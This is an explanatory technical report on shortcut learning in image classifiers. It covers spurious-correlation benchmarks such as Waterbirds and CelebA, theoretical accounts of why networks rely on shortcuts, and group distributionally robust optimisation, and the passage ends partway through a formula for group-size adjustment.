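# How image classifiers can be trained to avoid shortcuts, and what each method assumes

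## What is a shortcut in an image classifier, and how is reliance on one measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "landbird" and "waterbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output from the pixels using many adjustable weights. Training adjusts those weights until the outputs agree with the labels people have given a set of example images. A label gives the correct class but not the reason for it. If most waterbirds in the set are on water, a network can match most of the labels by detecting water, and will then misclassify a mallard in a forest. Researchers call this shortcut learning and have proposed many training methods to counter it.

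The usual test case is a dataset named Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put together for this purpose. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, whose annotations give the species and the exact outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background and 5% the other one, which gives 4,795 images in four groups:

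| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Some papers report these four numbers with the birds swapped. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) contains the same swap. The correct labels are those of Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. The swap matters because it makes waterbirds, the rarer class, appear to outnumber landbirds by more than three to one.

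Now take a classifier that outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land, and that ignores the bird altogether. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on every one of the other 240. Ordinary training has only a weak incentive to do better. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it selects the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

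$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the network's output for that image gets worse. Every image has the same weight in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the total weight.

To make the failure visible one has to break the average up. A group is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the attribute in question, here the background, so that two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The majority groups are those in which the usual pairing of label and background holds; in the minority groups it fails. If group $g$ has $n_g$ images in the evaluation set, the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on that group is

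$$\text{Acc}_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy then follow:

$$\text{Avg}(f) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\, \text{Acc}_g(f).$$

The background-only classifier scores 100% on both majority groups and 0% on both minority groups. Its average accuracy on the training set is 95.0% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

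Average accuracy depends on how common each group is in the evaluation set. The Waterbirds validation and test sets contain 1,199 and 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, because a 5% share would have left too few minority images for a reliable estimate. The background-only classifier is therefore right half the time on the test set. Sagawa and colleagues instead report an average that weights the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, which brings the figure back to 95.0%. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on this weighting. Sagawa and colleagues also acknowledge that the balanced validation set makes tuning easier than it would be in practice, where the available images would normally be as skewed as the training images.

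Real networks fall somewhere between the background-only rule and a proper bird classifier. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds by ERM until it converged. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on the test set. It classified the training images correctly in all four groups, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the failure showed only on new images. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is close to the background-only rule. The larger number of landbirds cannot alone explain this, because a network that always outputs "landbird" also has a worst-group accuracy of 0% but an average of only 76.8%. Low worst-group accuracy is therefore good evidence of background reliance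 only if the network does well on the same kind of bird in its usual surroundings.

The ERM figure also depends on the training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 74.9% worst-group accuracy with the same architecture and dataset but different training settings, including random crops and flips of the images. A method's gain over ERM therefore means little unless both figures come from the same set-up.

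### When an attribute counts as spurious

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In practice, a spurious correlation is a link between the label and an image attribute, called the spurious attribute, that holds in the training data but may not hold where the classifier is used. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the network picks up the shortcut because of its inductive biases, meaning that its architecture and training procedure favour some patterns over others. Because a shortcut is a property of the trained network, a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a network trained on it does not use.

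A core feature is one that defines the class, such as the shape of the bird. Some authors use "salient" instead, as Yang and colleagues do for the features that remain once the shortcut is gone. Other papers use "salient" in nearly the opposite sense, for the easy, conspicuous features that ERM picks up first, which in Waterbirds would include the background. This report uses "core feature" from here on.

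Whether an attribute is spurious depends on what the classifier is for, so it can't be determined from the images alone. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, in nature as well as in the dataset, so the background is real evidence of the type of bird. A classifier that will only be used on birds in their usual habitats loses useful information by ignoring it. The 2024 survey calls such correlations world-induced and contrasts them with sampling-induced ones, which come from how the data was collected. For example, if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset.

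A second way to measure reliance is to remove the suspected attribute from the image and see how much the accuracy changes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to name the background in Waterbirds images, which makes the bird the spurious attribute. The network's worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds present and 93.1% on the scenes without them, so it had been using the bird as a shortcut. Removing the attribute is easy with Waterbirds, because the images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but it is much harder with ordinary photographs.

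A correlation can be spurious whatever its strength. If the correlation is complete, the training set has no minority groups. The background-only classifier would then be right on every training image, and the labelled images would not determine which of the two features to use.

### The other test sets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs annotated with many facial attributes. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues introduced, the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset records it. The 162,770 training images comprise 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 women with other hair colours and 66,874 men with other hair colours. *Just Train Twice* (2021) classes the blond men and the non-blond women as minority groups because they break the dataset's association between blond hair and women, even though the non-blond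 women are the largest of the four groups.

CelebA also differs from Waterbirds in that gender alone would be a poor substitute for the label, hair colour. A rule that outputs "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is right on only 55.1% of the training images, whereas a rule that outputs "not blond" for everybody is right on 85.1%. Gender can still cause errors when a network combines it with other evidence. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, and a network that uses this difference needs much stronger signs of blond hair to label a man blond. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA and 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Their tuned version reached 47.8% worst-group accuracy, but the test group has only about 180 images, which alone gives a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Differences of two or three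 points between methods on this dataset may well be chance.

Yang and colleagues make the task harder by removing both minority groups from the training set, so that gender and hair colour correlate completely. They do the same for a second CelebA task, in which "attractive" is the label and smiling is the spurious attribute.

ColoredMNIST is an artificial dataset built from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues take its construction from earlier work on invariant prediction. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. Each label is then flipped with probability 25%, and the resulting noisy labels are used in both training and testing. Each image is coloured red or green to agree with its noisy label, except for a random 10% of images, which get the other colour. Colour therefore predicts the training label 90% of the time, and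 the shape of the digit only 75% of the time. When the two disagree, colour is right three times as often as shape (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075), so the most accurate classifier on the training distribution uses only colour and ignores the digit.

ColoredMNIST is in one respect a more severe test than Waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the digit can score at most 75%, whereas in Waterbirds the bird determines the label without error, so a classifier loses no accuracy by using it. The ColoredMNIST test images reverse the link between colour and label. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ERM classifier scored 87.8% on images like those in training and 17.8% on the reversed ones. Such results should be compared with the 75% ceiling.

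A second dataset with almost the same name, the ColorMNIST of Kirichenko and colleagues, has five classes, each a pair of digits, and five colours. Each class is assigned one colour, and they vary the share of its images that have that colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, a small network trained by ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. Accuracy fell to 85.1% when the share was 80%, to 66.0% at 90%, to 40.8% at 95%, and to zero at 99.5%. Reliance on a shortcut is evidently a matter of degree, and most of the drop here came after the share passed 90%.

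Each image in the Dominoes datasets stacks two small pictures. The upper picture is always a handwritten 0 or 1. The lower picture determines the label and shows either a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. Depending on the variant, the upper picture agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. In the test set, all four combinations are equally common. The upper pictures are much easier to tell apart than the lower ones, which makes Dominoes the closest thing to a pure shortcut. When the upper picture always agreed with the label in training, Kirichenko and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 0% for ERM. On the clothing variant, Yang and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 0.61% and an average accuracy of 50.4%, almost exactly what a classifier would score if it used only the upper picture.

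The remaining task is detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained for this had learned to recognise metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans. The hospitals diagnosed pneumonia at different rates, so the token predicted the label. To reproduce this in a controlled setting, Yang and colleagues assembled about 20,000 scans, roughly half from the United States National Institutes of Health and half from CheXpert, another public collection. They chose the scans so that 90% of the first half show no pneumonia and 90% of the second half do, which means that a rule using the source alone would be right on 90% of the training scans. The source is the spurious attribute, and the network can infer it from traces that the X-ray machine leaves in the background. The two minority groups have about 1,000 images each. The ERM classifier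 had an average test accuracy of 85.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 10.3%. This task has no standard dataset, and researchers have assembled their own from public or private archives, so pneumonia figures from different papers are not comparable.

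## Why does every method need an assumption beyond the labelled images?

Suppose someone deletes the 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set, so that every waterbird is shown on water and every landbird on land. A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background are then both right on every remaining image. Holding back some of these images for validation would not distinguish the two classifiers, because the pairing is the same, and neither would adding a million more images from the same source. If a training method returns the bird classifier, something other than the labelled images must explain why.

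D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance on the training distribution. In their experiments, networks that differed only in the random seed scored similarly on ordinary test data but differently on tests that probed particular behaviours. They distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution must use the spurious attribute. ColoredMNIST is a structural conflict, since colour predicts the noisy label better than the digit does. The reduced Waterbirds set is not, because the background classifier only equals the bird classifier on it, and no classifier can do better.

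### The ε-optimal set

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give this a formal definition. Let $p$ be a distribution over images and labels, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of classifiers under consideration, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of classifier $f$ on $p$. The ε-optimal set, for some $\varepsilon \ge 0$, is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

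For small $\varepsilon$, the set consists of the classifiers that generalise well within the source distribution, and their predictions on that distribution are nearly identical. For example, suppose the loss is the error rate and there are two classes. Wherever two classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong, so two members of the set disagree on at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of the source images.

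In a simple example, each image consists of a core feature $c$ (the bird) and a spurious attribute $s$ (the background), each either +1 or −1, and the label is $y = c$. In training, $s$ always equals $c$. In a balanced target distribution, all four combinations of $c$ and $s$ are equally common.

| $c$ | $s$ | Share of training images | Share of target images | Bird rule, $f = c$ | Background rule, $f = s$ |
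|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 50% | 25% | right | right |
| −1 | −1 | 50% | 25% | right | right |
| +1 | −1 | 0% | 25% | right | wrong |
| −1 | +1 | 0% | 25% | right | wrong |

Both rules score 100% in training, so both belong to the ε-optimal set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. On the target, the bird rule scores 100% and the background rule 50%. A single labelled image from either of the last two rows would show which rule is intended. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, where one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough. That label gives information about the purpose of the task that the training set lacks.

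### What changes when 5% of the images break the correlation

With the minority images back in the training set, the background rule has an error rate of 5%, while the bird rule still makes no errors. For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.05, the background rule is no longer in the ε-optimal set, and ordinary validation ranks the two rules correctly. Yet the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0% on the full dataset, because a network can use the background for most images and fit the exceptions another way.

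In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two mechanisms that lead classifiers to rely on shortcuts even when the core feature determines the label and is easy to learn. They call these mechanisms statistical skew and geometric skew.

Statistical skew arises from the way gradient descent begins. Take a linear classifier with score $w_c c + w_s s$, where $c = y$, and where $s = By$ with probability $p$ and $-By$ otherwise. The number $B > 0$ is the strength of the spurious attribute. At the start of training the loss is about the same on every image, so the first update moves the weights in the direction

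$$\big(\mathbb{E}[yc],\ \mathbb{E}[ys]\big) = \big(1,\ (2p-1)B\big).$$

If $p = 0.95$, the second entry is $0.9B$, so the weight on the background grows faster than the weight on the bird whenever $B$ exceeds about 1.11, even though the background disagrees with the label in 5% of the images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the same inequality as $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_c$ is the strength of the core feature. In its experiments on synthetic data, a linear model's behaviour changed at the predicted boundary.

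Longer training corrects this only slowly. With the exponential loss $e^{-yh}$, where $h$ is the score, the average loss in the example is

$$p\,e^{-(w_c + Bw_s)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_c - Bw_s)}.$$

For any fixed $w_c$ this is smallest at $Bw_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.47 for $p = 0.95$. The background's contribution settles near that constant, while $w_c$ grows with the logarithm of the training time $t$. The ratio of the background's contribution to $w_c$ therefore falls like $1/\ln t$, so halving it requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of this form for a wider class of tasks. In this small example the classifier eventually classifies the minority images correctly, but a background feature stronger than any in training can still mislead it.

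To test this in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of the same images and added a spurious feature that matched the label in only one copy. They then duplicated the images in that copy until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new objects, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature, with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

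Geometric skew comes from the exceptions being cheap to fit. In measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more images a linear classifier had to separate by a fixed margin, the larger its weights had to be. Let $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the smallest weight vector that separates all the training images by core features alone, and $\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|$ the size of the smallest one that does so for the minority images. With few minority images the ratio $r = \|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|/\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$ is small. It then takes less total weight to handle the majority by background and use the core features just strongly enough for the minority. Under some conditions gradient descent converges to the separating classifier with the smallest weights, and for $B = 1$ the background weight of that classifier satisfies

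$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

As $r$ approaches 0, the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background changes the score by $2w_s$, so an image classified correctly by a margin of 1 ends up misclassified by about 1. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces $w_s$ towards 0. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the Waterbirds network showed a similar pattern. It had fitted all 56 waterbirds on land and still failed on many new ones.

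Training does not always fail when few images break the correlation. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small networks on points from four well-separated clusters in the plane. Ordinary training stayed robust until about 99% of the points came from the source with the correlation. The shortcut returned when they gave the core feature a more complicated decision boundary, and it affected small networks more than large ones. When they made the clusters overlap, so that the core feature could no longer determine the label, larger networks were more vulnerable. This suggests that the result depends on how hard the core feature is to learn as well as on how many images break the correlation.

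### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration of how far this bias can go. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. A linear feature, with one class on each side of a threshold, needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

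Their main synthetic dataset had 50 features, one linear and the rest 5-slab, each sufficient to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some of them across the test examples and measured how well the network still ranked the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the slab features at once. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. They repeated the experiment with images like those in the digit-and-vehicle variant of Dominoes. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, used only the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when it had to classify the vehicles alone.

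Another of their experiments is closer to the case with 5% minority images. They added noise to the linear feature, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while each of the remaining features, now 7-slab, still determined the label completely. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained on all the features reached between 94.0% and 94.9%, at least five points lower, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 50%, which shows that they relied on it. Their training accuracy was 98.4% or higher, which suggests that they had memorised most of the exceptions. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome. Neither combining several independently trained networks nor adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs, made the networks use the complex features on these datasets.

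Evidence of this kind comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of "feature", and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) contains a similar criticism of older ways of measuring simplicity bias. A network may also have learned a feature that its output doesn't use. Kirichenko and colleagues could often recover core features from ordinarily trained networks by retraining the last layer.

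More recent work treats the bias as one side of a trade-off. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A predictor $q$ has a fixed cost $L(q)$, the number of bits needed to describe it, and an average cost per image $D(q)$, the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. For $N$ images the total is $L(q) + N\,D(q)$, so the core feature becomes the cheaper choice once

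$$N > \frac{L(q_{\text{core}}) - L(q_{\text{shortcut}})}{D(q_{\text{shortcut}}) - D(q_{\text{core}})}.$$

When 5% of images are exceptions, encoding the labels takes 0.286 bits per image with the background rule and none with the bird rule. The difference is about 1,370 bits over the 4,795 Waterbirds images, so on this account the bird rule is preferred only if its description is no more than 1,370 bits longer. Training on other photographs beforehand can shorten that description. If background and bird type are completely correlated, neither rule needs any bits per image, so no amount of data from the same source will cause a switch to the bird rule.

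Marty and colleagues tested the theory on variants of ColoredMNIST. Across their settings, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. Their theory assumes that each candidate predictor uses a single type of feature, whereas real networks moved gradually from one to another. They also found a case in which simplicity bias helped. When each image carried a watermark that was highly predictive but hard to learn, networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark with more data. An experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) supports this finding. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, did better than Muon, a newer one that learns features at more similar rates, when a spurious pixel was faint, but worse when the pixel was bright. The premise that the shortcut is simpler than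 the core feature can therefore be false for a particular dataset.

### Two impossibility results

More varied data does not by itself remove the need for such premises. Suppose the background predicts the label better in some parts of the training set than in others, while the bird predicts it equally well throughout. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that an algorithm cannot, in general, identify the feature with the stable relationship if nobody has recorded which part each image comes from. They call the parts environments and define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. Their theorem applies to any pooled distribution of inputs and labels in which the spurious features are related to the label. For each such distribution, another process generates exactly the same distribution but has different invariant features, including some that were spurious in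 the original process.

Their example has two equally large environments and a digit image with a shape and a colour:

| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other | shape |
| Process B | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments | colour |

When the environments are pooled, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time under both process A and process B. Each combination of shape, colour and label also has the same frequency under both. Lin and colleagues built a dataset from each process and tested on images in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 10% of the time. EIIL, which infers the environments from the behaviour of an ERM network, scored 67.2% on A and 17.8% on B. ERM scored 14.5% on A and 80.1% on B. Invariant risk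 minimisation, which was given the true environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, scored 66.4% on A and 84.7% on B.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that finds the invariant features from input–label pairs alone, whatever process generated them. It does not stop a method from working where its premise happens to hold, as EIIL did on process A. It also leaves room for additional information. Suppose each image comes with a further variable $Z$, such as the time or place of the photograph, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a division of the images into environments according to $Z$. Writing $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label, the ZIN method needs two conditions:

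$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \ \text{ for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \ \text{ for some } \rho.$$

Given some technical assumptions, two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select the invariant features $X_v$, and it can fail if either is violated. The first is that knowing the environment adds no information about the label once $X_v$ is known. The second is that every spurious feature $X_s^k$ has a relationship with the label that changes under at least one division of the data into environments. The guarantee extends to linear combinations of features but not to general neural feature extractors. In a CelebA task with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, ZIN used seven other facial annotations as its auxiliary information $Z$ and reached 67.3% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 47.6% for ERM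 and 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with access to gender.

The other result concerns disentangled representations, which keep each independent factor of variation, such as the bird or the background, in a separate part of the feature vector. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) consider learning such a representation from unlabelled images. They assume at least two factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. They prove that infinitely many invertible transformations of the factors leave the distribution of $\mathbf{z}$ unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A model built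 on the mixed factors generates the same images as one built on the originals, so we cannot tell from the images which set is right.

This rules out unsupervised disentanglement for arbitrary image-generating processes. A model may still succeed on particular data if its built-in preferences match that data, and the result does not cover learning with labels. Class labels add information, but when the bird and the background are completely correlated, the labels are equally related to both and so do not separate them. Chroma-VAE, for instance, also assumes that the shortcut is easier to compress into a small part of the representation. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. They found that the random seed and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without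 labels for the factors.

### What can break the tie

The methods against shortcuts draw on five main kinds of additional knowledge or assumption.

| Addition to the labelled images | How it favours the bird rule | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Training can give more weight to images that break the correlation | There are no minority images, or nobody has annotated the relevant attribute |
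| A few minority images | The background rule gets them wrong | They are too few to learn from or to give a reliable estimate |
| A known attribute and a causal graph linking it to image and label | The graph implies an independence that training can enforce | The graph is wrong, or the attribute is unrecorded |
| Unlabelled target images | They include images on which the two rules disagree | The target has the same correlation, or nobody can determine which rule is right |
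| The premise that the shortcut is simpler than the core feature | Training can treat whatever the network learns most easily as the shortcut | The core feature is the simpler one, or both are about equally simple |

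## What can be done when every training image carries a group label?

If every Waterbirds training image has a background label, training can minimise the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Other researchers had proposed the objective earlier for different problems, and Sagawa and colleagues made it work for large image networks. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that researchers often use methods with group labels as an upper bound when judging other methods.

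### From mixtures of groups to the worst group

Let $P_g$ be the distribution of images in group $g$ and $L_g(\theta)$ the expected loss on it. A test distribution that mixes the $m$ groups in proportions $q_1, \dots, q_m$ has expected loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. Group DRO looks for the classifier with the smallest loss under the worst possible proportions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta),$$

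where $\Delta_m$ is the set of all non-negative proportions that add up to 1. For any such $q$,

$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \Big(\sum_g q_g\Big) \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta),$$

and the two sides are equal when $q$ puts all its weight on the worst group. The maximum over infinitely many mixtures is therefore just the largest of the group losses, which in Waterbirds means the largest of four numbers. ERM, by comparison, minimises the loss for a single mixture, the one in the training set.

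Sagawa and colleagues use the groups to train the classifier only for distribution shifts that somebody has reason to expect. Guarding against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution would be more cautious, but it would include implausible distributions and make the classifier too pessimistic.

Group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change, but it assumes that the images within each group keep the same distribution. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped notably, although every group label was still correct. Group DRO also doesn't help if the correlation is complete, because there are then no minority groups to give weight to.

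### The algorithm

Computing all the group losses over the whole training set before every step would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and update it together with the network. The weights can start out equal, at $1/m$, and each step then goes as follows, in the form that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also gives:

1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, each with equal probability, and draw an image $x$ with label $y$ from it.
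2. Raise that group's weight according to the loss: $q'_g = q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; (x, y))\big)$. The other weights stay as they were.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the network, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x, y))$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the network change. In practice, each step uses a batch of images. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes a batch version in which every group's weight rises according to its average loss in the batch. A gradient step on the weighted sum of those averages then updates the network.

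Here is one such update for Waterbirds, with invented losses typical of a network that relies on the background, and with $\eta_q = 0.1$:

| Group | Average loss | Old weight | After multiplying by $\exp(0.1 \times \text{loss})$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.232 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.274 | 0.251 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0.280 |
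| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.258 | 0.237 |

The weighted loss is now 0.88, and waterbirds on land account for 64% of it. Under ERM, the same losses would average 0.20, and waterbirds on land would account for 12% of that. A single update changes the weights only a little, but if the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, waterbirds on land would have 86% of the weight. Normally their loss falls before then, and the weight moves towards another group.

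An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex in $\theta$, which is not the case for neural networks. The running time per pass through the data differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

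### When the network fits every training image

Suppose the network trains until all four losses fall to 0.001. The multiplier in step 2 is then $\exp(0.0001)$, or 1.0001, so the group weights hardly change. The gradients are also close to zero, whatever weight multiplies them. A network with zero loss on every training image is optimal under both ERM and group DRO, even if it relies on the background and fails on new images.

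Group DRO therefore needs something that stops the network from fitting every training image. Sagawa and colleagues compared three training regimes with ResNet-50. The first added a standard $\ell_2$ penalty, $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$, to the loss to discourage large weights, with $\lambda = 0.0001$. They trained for 300 passes through the data on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The second raised $\lambda$ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The third, early stopping, kept the standard penalty but stopped after one pass. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

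| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

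The CelebA results closely match the argument. Under the standard penalty, both methods fit the training set and reach the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. Under a strong penalty, the network cannot fit every training image, so the objective determines which images it misclassifies. ERM misclassifies more of the rare group because those errors add little to the average loss. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss instead, and its worst-group test accuracy is 48.9 percentage points higher than ERM's.

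Regularisation without group weights lowers worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%. However, the researchers also cut the learning rate to keep training stable, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so the penalty was not the only change between the regimes.

On Waterbirds, group DRO with standard regularisation reached a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9%, against 60.0% for ERM. This contradicts Sagawa and colleagues' statement that group DRO brought no improvement under standard regularisation. Chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the gap, since it gives each figure a standard deviation of about two points. The group weights may have affected which features the network learned early in training, before the losses vanished, but Sagawa and colleagues did not test this. Their statement holds for CelebA and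 nearly holds for their text dataset, where group DRO scored 66.4% against 65.7% for ERM.

Group DRO lowers average accuracy only slightly. With early stopping, its average was 93.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.8% for ERM, and 91.8% on CelebA, compared with 94.6% for ERM. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO had the higher average, 96.6% compared with 95.7%.

### Adjusting for the size of a group

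Even the strongly penalised network did not generalise equally well to all groups. On Waterbirds its accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Equal training losses would therefore still leave the smallest group worse off at test time. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add a term that is larger for small groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

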